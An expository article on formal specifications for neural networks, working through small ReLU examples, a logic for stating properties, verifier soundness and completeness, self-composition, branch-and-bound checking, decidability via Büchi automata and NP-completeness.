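# Formal specifications of neural network correctness: which properties can be stated precisely and why that matters

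## What it means for a neural network to be correct

A formal specification of a neural network is a mathematical statement about the network's inputs and outputs that is either true or false of that network. For example, "the output is always the larger of the two inputs" is a formal specification, but "the network recognises dogs" is not, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a picture of a dog. Formal verification tries to prove whether a specification holds for every input it covers, whereas testing checks a finite sample of inputs.

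*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the practice of proving programs correct to Alan Turing, who proved in 1949 that a short program of his always halts and returns the factorial of its input. Turing could do this because the factorial has a definition to check the program against. Most neural networks perform tasks that have no such definition, which is largely why people use neural networks for them. So one has to ask what could be proved about a network before asking how to prove it.

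### The network as a function

A trained feed-forward network is a fixed function from vectors of real numbers to vectors of real numbers. For example, a classifier of handwritten digits may take a 28-by-28-pixel image as a vector of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1 and return ten scores, one for each digit. Whether the network satisfies a specification depends only on this function, not on how the network was trained.

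The function is a chain of layers, each taking the output of the one before. A layer has a weight matrix W, a bias vector b and an activation function σ, and it maps its input x to σ(Wx + b). Each row of W belongs to one neuron, which multiplies its inputs by the weights in that row, adds the products and its bias, and passes the sum through σ. The map from x to Wx + b is affine, meaning it uses only addition and multiplication by constants. The usual activation function in work on verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

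A ReLU network applies the ReLU function after every affine map except, usually, the last. The layers between the input and that last map are its hidden layers. Every such network computes a continuous, piecewise linear function (Hertrich, Basu and colleagues, 2021, *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*). Finitely many flat-sided regions make up the input space, and the network is an affine map within each one. Even a network with millions of weights therefore consists of simple pieces, though there may be an enormous number of them.

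A classifier must also turn its scores into a class. The argmax of a vector is the index of its largest entry, or the set of such indices if there is a tie, and the classifier's answer is the class with that index. Ties rarely matter in practice, but a proof must cover them. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) break ties by taking the smallest index. Many classifiers first convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which preserves their order and so leaves the argmax unchanged.

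### Two running examples

Bollig also gives two networks small enough to work through by hand. Both have two inputs (x₁ and x₂), three hidden neurons (with values h₁, h₂ and h₃) and one output. All hidden biases are zero.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) |
| h₂ | ReLU(x₂) | ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) |
| h₃ | ReLU(−x₂) | ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) |
| Output | h₁ + h₂ − h₃ | 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07 |

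Network A comes from Hertrich and colleagues, who wanted to know how many hidden layers a ReLU network needs to compute a given function. *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that two are always enough. Network A computes the maximum of its two inputs, x₁ and x₂. At most one of x₂ and −x₂ is positive, so ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) equals x₂. The output is therefore ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which equals x₁ when x₁ is the larger input and x₂ otherwise. At the input (3, 2), the hidden values are 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3.

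Network B is harder to interpret. At (3, 2) its hidden neurons compute 0.99 + 0.4 = 1.39, −0.3 + 2.26 = 1.96 and 3.09 − 2.06 = 1.03. All three are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 0.24 · 1.39 + 0.84 · 1.96 + 0.97 · 1.03 + 0.07 = 3.0491. Bollig reports two other outputs, 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93). All three outputs are close to the larger input but not equal to it, so one might guess that the network was trained to find the maximum, though the weights alone don't show whether it was.

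### The parts of a specification

Whether Network B is correct depends on what we require of it. It fails if it must output the exact maximum, since it outputs 3.0491 instead of 3. If we allow some error, whether it passes depends on how much we allow and for which inputs.

A specification defines correctness as a relation that must hold for every input in a given region. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) write the standard form as an implication that must hold for all x: if the input x belongs to a set X, then the network's output f(x) belongs to a set Y. Authors from program verification call the first condition the precondition and the second the postcondition.

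The input region and the required relation can both be very concrete. Albarghouthi gives the example of a much-studied network for aircraft collision avoidance. Its inputs include the speeds of two aircraft, the angles between them and their distance. The network computes a score for each possible steering action, and the aircraft takes the action with the lowest score. One specification expresses the idea that a slow intruder far away is no reason for alarm. Its input region covers all situations in which the aircraft are at least 55,947 feet apart, the network's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, and the intruder flies at 60 feet per second or less. The required relation is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500.

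Because a specification must hold for all inputs in its region, a single input that breaks the relation makes it false. Such an input is called a counterexample. For example, (3, 2) is a counterexample to the claim that Network B computes the maximum. A finite list of inputs that satisfy the relation can't prove the specification true, because even a tiny region of real vectors contains infinitely many inputs.

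Some specifications relate several inputs to one another. A bank might require that two loan applicants who differ only in gender always receive the same decision. The input region is then a set of pairs, and a counterexample is a pair of applicants.

### What one can write down for an image classifier

The obvious specification for an image classifier, that it answers "dog" for every picture of a dog, is hard to state precisely. The required relation is easy to write, since the output for "dog" must be the largest. But defining the input region would mean saying, in terms of pixel values, which pictures show a dog. Bollig remarks that a person who could do that would probably not need the network any more. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for any task that imitates human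 perception.

Other requirements on the same classifier can be stated without defining "dog". A robustness specification starts with one picture that a person has labelled and requires the class to stay the same for every picture in which each pixel's brightness differs from the original by at most 0.1. For a picture of 784 pixels, 1,568 linear inequalities describe this set of pictures exactly. A person's judgement about one picture replaces the missing definition, and the inequalities extend that judgement to similar pictures.

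Bollig lists seven specifications that can be stated precisely. A network may have to compute the maximum of its inputs, or sort them. Its output may have to stay the same when its inputs are reordered (permutation invariance), or be reordered in the same way (permutation equivariance). A decision may have to be independent of sensitive attributes such as gender, or robust to small perturbations. The seventh requires two networks to choose the same class for every input in some region, so that an engineer could replace a large network with a smaller one. Bollig expresses all seven in a single logical language.

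### Full and partial specifications

The specifications for computing a maximum and for sorting are full, meaning that they fix the output for every input. The sorting specification requires that the outputs be in ascending order and that they be a rearrangement of the inputs. Both requirements are needed, because a network that always returns zeros satisfies the first and a network that copies its input satisfies the second.

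Full specifications are rare for the tasks that people usually train networks on, because someone who can state the right output for every input can often just write a program that computes it. Bollig concedes that computing the maximum is not a typical machine-learning task, because there is no hidden pattern for the network to discover in data. Albarghouthi goes further and calls functional correctness, a proof that the network implements a given mathematical function, an unrealistic goal in deep learning. But Seshia and colleagues mention networks that learn to sort or to process strings, and the complete specifications of ordinary programming apply to these unchanged.

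A partial specification constrains the output without determining it. Invariance and robustness are partial specifications, and a useless network can satisfy them. A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust. The collision-avoidance specification is also partial. A network can keep the score for doing nothing below 1,500 and still make the aircraft turn if the score for turning is even lower. Proving a partial specification rules out only one kind of failure. A full specification implies many partial ones. For example, the proof that Network A computes the maximum of its two inputs also proves that swapping them never changes the output.

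### Testing and proof

Developers normally judge a network by its test accuracy, the share of correct answers on a sample of labelled inputs kept out of training. The sample is always a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. For example, there are about 10^1888 different 784-pixel images with 256 brightness levels per pixel. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described this limit when he said, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs" (Buxton and Randell, 1970, *Software Engineering Techniques*, the report of a 1969 NATO conference in Rome).

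Someone who tested Network B only on (3, 2) and (4, 9) would see errors of 0.049 and 0.026 and might conclude that it finds the maximum to within 0.1, but at (4, 93) its error is 0.21.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the report on the field's annual contest, gives both test accuracy and certified accuracy for realistic image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. One network classifies 83.54% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy is 66.04%, the share of pictures for which a program proved that the answer stays correct when every colour value shifts by up to 2/255 of its range. For another 6.58%, the program reached no result within 1,000 seconds. The remaining correctly classified pictures, about 11% of the total, each have a counterexample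 within the permitted shift.

A wider version of the same network has a higher test accuracy, 85.37%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%. The share of correctly classified pictures with a counterexample is again about 11%, while the share without a result has grown to 14.33%. The lower certified accuracy therefore doesn't show that the wider network is more fragile, because certified accuracy depends on both the network and the power of the program that searches for proofs.

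Proof does not replace testing, because test labels record human knowledge of what the pictures show, which no formula supplies. A network can be provably robust and still misclassify most pictures. Certified accuracy is informative because it counts a test picture only if the network's output matches the human label and is proved to stay the same throughout a region around that picture.

### Verifiers, soundness and completeness

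A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and tries to prove that the specification holds or to find a counterexample. It reports that the specification holds, that a counterexample violates it, or that the result is unknown.

A verifier is sound if the specification is true whenever it answers "holds". It is complete if it always reaches an answer, though definitions of completeness vary somewhat. Liu and colleagues require that the verifier never return "unknown" and that every violation it reports be real, while Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require only that it confirm every true specification. Neither soundness nor completeness is much use alone. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound. If a program instead searches for counterexamples for a while and answers "holds" when it finds none, it is complete in the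 sense of Szász and colleagues, but the specification may still be false when it answers "holds".

When a sound verifier is incomplete, the cause is usually a deliberate shortcut. Suppose both inputs of Network A lie between 0 and 1, and the specification is that the output is at most 1. The specification holds because the output is the larger input. A fast verifier might bound each hidden neuron separately: h₁ lies between 0 and 1, h₂ lies between 0 and 1, and h₃ is 0. Adding these bounds gives an output between 0 and 2. The bounds are valid, but they ignore that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 1, since h₂ is 1 only when x₂ is 1, which makes h₁ 0. So the verifier cannot confirm the specification and returns "unknown". *FAME* (2026), a paper on provably sufficient explanations of network outputs, describes the same "don't know" state for bounds that are too loose to prove a true property.

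Soundness in this sense is a property of the mathematical method, which treats the network as a function on real numbers. A deployed network runs in rounded computer arithmetic, and the verifier is a program that may have bugs. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples that the usual search methods miss, then ran verifiers on them. Three leading tools, α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, reported proofs of specifications that the planted counterexamples refute.

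The annual competition also penalises wrong answers heavily, awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for a wrong one. In the main track of 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for 8 of the 13 tools. The number of cases ranged from one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for an unfinished prototype. The organisers usually do not know the right answer, so when two tools disagree, they accept the violation only if the tool that reported it supplies a valid counterexample, which they can check by running the network once. They have no comparable check when a tool reports only that the property holds.

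## A logic for writing specifications

A program can check a specification only if the specification's language has a fixed grammar and meaning. Bollig builds such a language by adding a single kind of statement about neural networks to linear real arithmetic, an established logic of linear inequalities.

### Linear real arithmetic

The inequalities compare terms. A term is a rational number, a variable multiplied by a rational number, or a sum of terms, so 0.5x + 3y − 7 is a term and x · y is not. If s and t are terms, x is a variable, and φ and ψ are formulas, then these are formulas too:

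- s ≤ t
- ¬φ, read "not φ"
- φ ∨ ψ, read "φ or ψ"
- ∃x. φ, read "there is a real number x such that φ"

All other symbols are abbreviations. "φ and ψ" (φ ∧ ψ) stands for ¬(¬φ ∨ ¬ψ), "if φ then ψ" (φ ⇒ ψ) for ¬φ ∨ ψ, and "for every x, φ" (∀x. φ) for ¬∃x. ¬φ. The equation s = t stands for s ≤ t ∧ t ≤ s. Absolute values can be expressed too. Albarghouthi points out that |x| ≤ 5 means the same as x ≤ 5 ∧ −x ≤ 5.

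The formula x ≤ 0.2y is true for x = 1 and y = 10 but false for x = 3 and y = 10. Its variables are free, meaning that no ∃ or ∀ binds them. A formula without free variables is called a sentence. A specification has to be a sentence so that it is true or false without choosing values for variables. One of Bollig's examples, ∀x. ∀y. ∃z. (x < z ∧ z < y), is false because no z is above x and below y when x is larger than y. Adding the condition x < y gives ∀x. ∀y. (x < y ⇒ ∃z. (x < z ∧ z < y)), which is true because z can be the midpoint of x and y.

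Many specifications mention a maximum or an argmax, and both reduce to inequalities. The abbreviation x = max(y₁, …, yₙ) stands for

(x = y₁ ∨ … ∨ x = yₙ) ∧ y₁ ≤ x ∧ … ∧ yₙ ≤ x.

Without the part in brackets, any sufficiently large number would count as the maximum. For a set K of indices, argmax(y) = K means that yᵢ equals the maximum for every i in K and for no other i. Bollig expresses that two vectors have the same argmax by using "or" to join one formula for each possible K: both vectors have argmax {1}, or both have argmax {2}, or both have argmax {1, 2}, and so on. With ten classes there are 1,023 non-empty sets K, so the short notation stands for 1,023 formulas joined together.

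This abbreviation compares whole argmax sets, so it is slightly stricter than comparing the chosen classes. For example, if ties go to the smallest index, the outputs (1, 1) and (1, 0) both give class 1. Their argmax sets are {1, 2} and {1}, so the formula distinguishes them.

### Adding networks to the logic

Neural network logic is linear real arithmetic with one more kind of formula:

N(x₁, …, xₘ) = (y₁, …, yₙ).

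Here N is a network with m inputs and n outputs. The formula is true if N, run on the values of x₁, …, xₘ, returns the values of y₁, …, yₙ. For example, the claim that Network A never exceeds 1 when both of its inputs lie between 0 and 1 becomes

∀x₁, x₂, y. (A(x₁, x₂) = y ∧ 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 ∧ 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 ⇒ y ≤ 1).

The letter A names one network with particular weights. It is not a variable, so this logic cannot express "there is a network such that". *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2024) uses a closely related logic with a function symbol F in place of a named network. The paper comes from database research and treats a formula as a query, which a data scientist could run on every network in a repository to retrieve those that satisfy it.

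### Translating a ReLU network into inequalities

For ReLU networks, the new kind of formula is a convenience. Bollig shows how to translate it, neuron by neuron, into an equivalent formula of linear real arithmetic.

Each neuron's weighted sum, including its bias, becomes a linear equation. For the first hidden neuron of Network A, it is z₁ = x₁ − x₂. ReLU adds two cases joined by "or": (z₁ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) ∨ (z₁ > 0 ∧ h₁ = z₁). A neuron without ReLU, such as the output neuron, needs only its equation. All neurons must behave correctly at once, so "and" joins their formulas. The intermediate values z and h are neither inputs nor outputs of the network, and ∃ binds them. The result for Network A is:

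```
∃z₁, z₂, z₃, h₁, h₂, h₃. (
     z₁ = x₁ − x₂  ∧  ((z₁ ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) ∨ (z₁ > 0 ∧ h₁ = z₁))
  ∧  z₂ = x₂       ∧  ((z₂ ≤ 0 ∧ h₂ = 0) ∨ (z₂ > 0 ∧ h₂ = z₂))
  ∧  z₃ = −x₂      ∧  ((z₃ ≤ 0 ∧ h₃ = 0) ∨ (z₃ > 0 ∧ h₃ = z₃))
  ∧  y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ )
```

Only x₁, x₂ and y are free. For x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2 and y = 3, the formula is true, because z = (1, 2, −2) and h = (1, 2, 0) satisfy every line. For the same inputs and y = 4, it is false, because the inputs determine z, z determines h, and the last line then holds only for y = 3.

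Substituting this formula for A(x₁, x₂) = y turns the sentence about outputs of at most 1 into a sentence of pure linear real arithmetic. The translation of network B has the same form but different numbers. For example, its first equation is z₁ = 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂. In a deeper network, the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and ∃ binds these shared values as well.

The formula grows only in proportion to the size of the network, but each ReLU adds an "or" between two cases. Network A has three ReLUs, so there are eight combinations of cases. Two can't occur, because x₂ and −x₂ are never both positive. In each of the other six, y is a linear expression in x₁ and x₂. A network with a thousand ReLUs has 2^1000 combinations, which is the main reason checking specifications can take so much computation.

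Albarghouthi gives an equivalent translation that replaces the disjunction with "if z > 0 then h = z" and "if z ≤ 0 then h = 0". The earliest such encoding he knows of is Pulina and Tacchella's, from 2010.

Activation functions with curved graphs have no exact translation. One example is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. Albarghouthi encloses its curve in boxes. For inputs between 0 and 1, his formula allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73. The formula covers everything the network does and some things it never does, so a proof based on it is still valid, but a counterexample may not be real.

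### Several runs and several networks

A sentence can contain more than one network formula. If it contains A(x₁, x₂) = y and B(x₁, x₂) = y′, both networks receive the same input, and the rest of the sentence can compare their outputs, for instance by requiring |y − y′| ≤ 0.1. A sentence can also describe one network's outputs on two inputs by containing N(x) = y and N(x′) = y′, where x and x′ are vectors. The bank that wants equal treatment for two loan applicants needs this second kind of sentence.

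In program verification, a hyperproperty is a property of several runs. Determinism is a standard example, discussed in *Products of Recursive Programs for Hypersafety Verification (Extended Version)* (2025). Showing that a program is non-deterministic requires two runs on the same input with different outputs.

Many verifiers accept only one network with one input vector. Self-composition adapts a two-run property to such a tool by placing two copies of the network side by side and treating them as one larger network. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) defines the result as the function that maps the pair (x, x′) to the pair (f(x), f(x′)). *CertiFair* (2022) gives the weights. If a layer of the original network has weight matrix W and bias b, the corresponding layer of the combined network has the matrix

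| | columns for x | columns for x′ |
|---|---|---|
| rows for the first copy | W | 0 |
| rows for the second copy | 0 | W |

and the bias b twice over. The zeros keep the copies from influencing each other. Applied to Network A, the construction yields a network with four inputs, six hidden neurons and two outputs. A counterexample for the combined network is one vector of four numbers, and cutting it in half gives the two inputs for the original network.

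The same idea works for two different networks. To compare A and B on a shared input, one stacks their first weight matrices vertically. The combined network has two inputs, six hidden neurons and two outputs.

Self-composition comes from computer security. According to *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), Barthe and colleagues adopted it to verify non-interference, the requirement that secret inputs not affect what outsiders can observe. Others then extended it to properties of any fixed number of runs. The construction can be awkward for ordinary programs. For example, two recursive programs running in parallel generally can't be rewritten as one recursive program. A feed-forward network has no recursion or loops, so two copies run side by side always form another feed-forward network.

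But the combined network has twice as many ReLUs, and the two inputs usually range over a large region. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) says that the verifiers available in 2017 could not handle robustness over a whole input space, which is a two-run property. It cites later work on robustness and fairness as evidence that such specifications have become feasible.

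### Injectivity and surjectivity

A network is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, mention generative models, inverse problems and likelihood estimation as applications where people need to invert a network, that is, to recover the input from the output. Injectivity makes this possible in principle. It is a property of two runs, and for Network A the specification is

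∀x₁, x₂, x₁′, x₂′, y. (A(x₁, x₂) = y ∧ A(x₁′, x₂′) = y ⇒ x₁ = x₁′ ∧ x₂ = x₂′).

The sentence is false, since the inputs (3, 2) and (3, 1) both give 3. Network B must fail too, because no continuous function from pairs of real numbers to single real numbers is injective.

A single layer can also be tested for injectivity. Froese and colleagues use a criterion from *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2022). The lines where the hidden neurons switch on or off divide the input space into regions, each with a fixed set of active neurons. The layer is injective exactly when, in every region, the weight rows of the active neurons determine the input uniquely. In Network A, only the second hidden neuron is active when x₂ is positive and larger than x₁. Its value is x₂, so the layer's output there doesn't depend on x₁. The inputs (0, 2) and (1, 2), for example, both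 produce the hidden values 0, 2 and 0. If every layer is injective, so is the whole network. The network can also be injective when a later layer is not, because that layer only has to distinguish the values that reach it.

A network is surjective if every possible output occurs for some input. For Network A, the specification is

∀y. ∃x₁, x₂. A(x₁, x₂) = y.

This sentence is true, because the input (y, y) gives the output y. The corresponding sentence for Network B is false, because no input produces 0. The network's hidden values are never negative, and its last layer multiplies them by positive weights and adds 0.07, so the output never falls below 0.07.

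A failure of injectivity is easier to confirm than a failure of surjectivity. To refute injectivity, one can find two different inputs with the same output and run the network on each to check. Refuting surjectivity requires choosing an output, such as 0, and proving that none of the infinitely many inputs produces it. This is harder because ∃ follows ∀ in the surjectivity formula, a pattern logicians call quantifier alternation.

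Some quantifier alternation is harmless because a network has exactly one output for each input. "There is an output y of N on x with property P" therefore means the same as "every output y of N on x has property P", so we can replace ∃ with ∀ when the variable stands for an output. We cannot do this in the surjectivity sentence, because there ∃ binds the inputs.

Froese and colleagues avoided the alternation for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Biases have no effect on whether such a network is surjective, so one can set them to zero. Multiplying the input by a positive number then multiplies the output by the same number. If the output is positive for one input and negative for another, scaling those two inputs reaches every real number. Network A is surjective by this test because A(1, 0) = 1 and A(−1, −1) = −1. Froese and colleagues left open how to characterise surjectivity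 for two or more outputs, which they suspect is harder to decide.

### How earlier specification languages compare

Albarghouthi's textbook writes specifications in three parts. The example about outputs of at most 1 looks like this:

{ 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 }  r ← A(x₁, x₂)  { r ≤ 1 }

The precondition is written on the left, the postcondition on the right, and one or more network runs between them. The runs can be of the same network or of different ones. The form resembles the triples that Tony Hoare introduced for ordinary programs in 1969. To check such a specification, Albarghouthi translates it into the formula "if the precondition and the network formulas hold, then the postcondition holds", which must be true for all values of the variables. In neural network logic, that is a sentence with only universal quantifiers (∀) at the front. Injectivity fits the three-part form, but surjectivity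 doesn't.

*SOCRATES* (Pham, Li and Sun, 2020) uses the same form, again with only ∀ at the front, in a software platform meant to unify the many separate tools for analysing networks. Users build the precondition and postcondition from ready-made functions, including the network itself, the index of its largest output and three measures of distance between inputs. One of these measures, Euclidean distance, involves squares and so goes beyond linear arithmetic. The language therefore allows more kinds of arithmetic than neural network logic, though fewer arrangements of quantifiers.

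Pham and colleagues collected 12,347 verification tasks and reported that their format could express every task they had encountered. Most of the networks and properties came from experiments with existing tools, which concentrate on robustness, fairness and limits on outputs. The collection therefore shows that published work rarely needed ∃, but it is little evidence of what users might want to specify. Grohe and colleagues likewise observe that linear formulas with only universal quantifiers cover many of the properties studied in verification.

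### What the logic cannot express

The grammar allows 3x but not x · y or x², which excludes some natural requirements. Albarghouthi describes a network that predicts how a pendulum moves from one moment to the next. Under the laws of physics, the pendulum's energy must never increase. The energy is mgh + 0.5ml²w², where h is the height, w is the angular velocity, and the mass m, gravity g and length l are constants. The term w² puts this requirement outside linear real arithmetic. Euclidean distance is excluded for the same reason. The logic can express the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates, and the largest single difference.

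Allowing products makes the logic more expressive, but checking its formulas takes much more computation, and even this logic can't express averages. Grohe and colleagues prove that none of its formulas is true for exactly those piecewise linear functions whose average between 0 and 1 is zero. They take two finite sets of points in that interval and construct a function that is zero except for an upward tooth at each point of the first set and a downward tooth of equal size at each point of the second. The average is zero exactly if the two sets have equally many points. A formula for "the average is zero" would therefore yield a formula for "these two sets are equally large", and logicians already knew that no such formula exists.

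The same teeth also rule out stating that a random input is as likely to give a positive output as a negative one, because all teeth are equally wide and so this is true exactly when the sets have the same size. The obstacle also affects the Shapley value, a popular measure of how much each input contributed to an output, which averages over many partly fixed inputs. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) lists the Shapley value as the only one of its example queries that the richer logic is not shown to express.

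The theorem concerns a single formula that works for every network. For one given network, a program can compute or estimate an average by other means. SOCRATES, for example, draws random inputs until a statistical test indicates whether the property holds with at least a chosen probability. The test can be wrong, with acceptable error rates that the user sets in advance, so its result is not a proof.

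The logic can express accuracy on a fixed test set. The specification defines a variable for each picture, equal to 1 if the network's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise, and requires the sum to be at least 8,354 out of 10,000. Checking this requires no proof, only running the network on the pictures. The logic cannot express average accuracy on all the pictures a camera might take, because that requires an average over infinitely many inputs and a correct label for each.

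The logic also cannot express how a network was built or trained, because it refers only to the relation between inputs and outputs. The network ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) has different weights from Network A but also computes the maximum. Because the two compute the same function, any sentence that is true of one is true of the other. No sentence can require that a network have fewer than a million neurons, that its developers leave certain data out of training, or that training start from random weights. If an engineer keeps a copy of the network from before a round of training, a sentence can name both versions and require them to agree on some region, but it treats them as two unrelated functions.

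## How specifications are checked, and what checking costs

A verifier proves a specification by showing that the whole input region contains no counterexample. It starts from the specification's negation. For the claim that Network A's output never exceeds 1 when its inputs lie between 0 and 1, the negation is that some x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 give an output above 1. Any such pair of inputs is a counterexample. The files that verifiers receive in the annual competition already contain the negation, so, as Ladner and colleagues explain, the answer "sat" (satisfiable) means that the specification fails and "unsat" means that it holds.

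Many verifiers first run a quick search for an input that violates the specification, often using projected gradient descent. This method starts at an input in the region, calculates which small change would bring the output closer to a violation, and takes a step in that direction. If the step leaves the region, the search moves back to the nearest point inside. If the search finds no violation, one may still exist, so the verifier must then analyze all inputs in the region at once.

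### Bounds and case splits on Network A

The simplest way to cover infinitely many inputs is interval bound propagation, the method from the first section that bounds each neuron separately. For Network A with both inputs between 0 and 1, it gives an output range of 0 to 2, while the true range is 0 to 1.

Linear bound propagation is more precise because it records how each neuron depends on the inputs. The second hidden neuron receives x₂, which is never negative here, so h₂ = x₂ exactly. The third receives −x₂, so h₃ = 0. Only the first neuron is undecided, since its weighted sum x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −1 to 1. On that range, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), which gives

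h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.

The output is therefore at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₂ = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5. For a lower bound, the verifier can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1, because ReLU(z) is never below it. With α = 0, the output is at least x₂, and so at least 0. The estimated range shrinks from [0, 2] to [0, 1.5], but the verifier still can't confirm that the output never exceeds 1.

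It now splits the problem in two at the point where the undecided neuron switches on:

- If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂. The output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0. The output is x₂, which also lies between 0 and 1.

Every input falls under one of the two cases, so the specification holds.

The split would not have been enough without the linear expressions. In the first case, plain intervals still allow h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1 together, because they don't capture the cancellation of x₂. Cutting the input square into smaller squares tightens the interval bounds only slowly. A grid of k by k squares gives an upper bound of 1 + 1/k, so proving that the output is at most 1.01 takes 10,000 squares. No finite grid is enough to prove that the output is at most 1, because the bound on the square at the corner (1, 1) always exceeds 1.

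### Branch and bound in current verifiers

Alternating between bounds and splits in this way is called branch and bound. If the bounds settle a case, the verifier drops it. Otherwise, it splits the case on another undecided neuron. Once every neuron in a case is decided, the network is an affine map there, and linear programming (the standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities) can settle the case. A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so the procedure must end if the arithmetic is exact.

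Albarghouthi divides verification methods into two families. Constraint-based methods translate the network and the specification into formulas and solve them. Abstraction-based methods run the network on a whole set of inputs at once, for example by using interval bounds. Researchers often call the first family complete and the second approximate, but branch and bound uses approximate bounds and becomes complete by splitting the problem into subproblems.

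Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026, as in the year before, combine linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, adjusts its bounding lines by gradient ascent to tighten the final bounds. It also includes the condition that defines each case, such as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, when computing the bounds. On smaller networks it can use a mixed-integer programming solver, which handles linear inequalities together with yes-or-no choices. NeuralSAT uses a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When it finds that a combination of cases is impossible, it records the conflict and avoids that combination afterward.

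How hard a network is to verify depends more directly on the number of undecided neurons than on the total number. Network A has eight combinations of cases, but only two remain on this input region because only one neuron is undecided. The competition benchmark Relusplitter uses a program that rewrites networks so that neurons that were always on or always off become undecided. The rewritten network computes the same function, so the specification is as true as before, but verification is harder. The tools α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved all 120 tasks in this benchmark, which includes both original and rewritten networks. NeuralSAT solved 108, and Bright, a newer tool, solved 82.

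### An algorithm for every specification

Branch and bound suits specifications that have only universal quantifiers, but it is not enough for surjectivity, which has ∃ after ∀. Bollig shows that neural network logic is decidable for ReLU networks, meaning that a single algorithm determines whether any given sentence of the logic is true. ReLU networks translate into linear real arithmetic, so an algorithm that decides linear real arithmetic is sufficient. His proof uses the logician J. Richard Büchi's idea from the 1960s of representing numbers as infinite words and formulas as machines that read them.

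A real number becomes a sign followed by binary digits. For example, 6.5 is +110•1000…, and also +110•0111…, just as 0.999… equals 1 in decimal notation. Several numbers form a single word if one writes them in rows with their points aligned and reads the columns as letters. The pair x = 1.5 and y = 3 looks like this:

```
x:  +  0  1  •  1  0  0  0  …
y:  +  1  1  •  0  0  0  0  …
```

A Büchi automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads such a word column by column. It accepts the word if it can pass through one of its final states infinitely often. Bollig constructs automata that accept exactly the words for which x = y, x ≤ y or x + y = z. Addition needs only finitely many states because the machine only has to track a single carry. Doubling a number means adding it to itself, and multiplying by 5 means doubling twice and adding the original number. To check x = (2/3)y,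 an automaton checks 3x = 2y.

Each logical symbol becomes an operation on automata. The automaton for "φ or ψ" accepts every word that the automaton for φ or the automaton for ψ accepts. The automaton for "not φ" is the complement of the one for φ, which accepts the words that the original rejects. For "there is a y such that φ", one deletes the row for y from every column, and the new automaton accepts a value of x exactly if some row for y would have made the old one accept. If y had more digits before the point than the other numbers, deleting its row leaves them with unnecessary leading zeros, so the automaton must be changed to also accept them without these zeros.

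Quantifiers bind every variable in a sentence, so no rows remain at the end. The sentence is true exactly when the final automaton accepts at least one input, and a program can check this in time proportional to the number of states and transitions.

The automata may be very large, since combining deletion with complementation can increase their size exponentially. Bollig cites later work showing that the smallest suitable automaton for a formula of linear real arithmetic has a size at most doubly exponential in the formula's length. Real arithmetic is still decidable with products of variables, which the pendulum's energy requires. Alfred Tarski proved this in the mid-twentieth century by a different method, and the later algorithm that Bollig cites can take doubly exponential time.

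### NP-completeness

Specifications with only one kind of quantifier are easier to check. Bollig considers existential formulas, which can use "there exists a number" but not "for every number". Deciding whether such a formula about ReLU networks can be satisfied is NP-complete.

A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning in time at most a fixed power of the input's length. For an existential formula, the evidence can be a list stating which case applies at each ReLU and each "or". Fixing those choices leaves only linear equations and inequalities, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. Finding the right list is the hard part, because there may be exponentially many. An NP-complete problem is in NP and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. No one knows whether any NP-complete problem has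 a polynomial-time algorithm, which is the P versus NP question.

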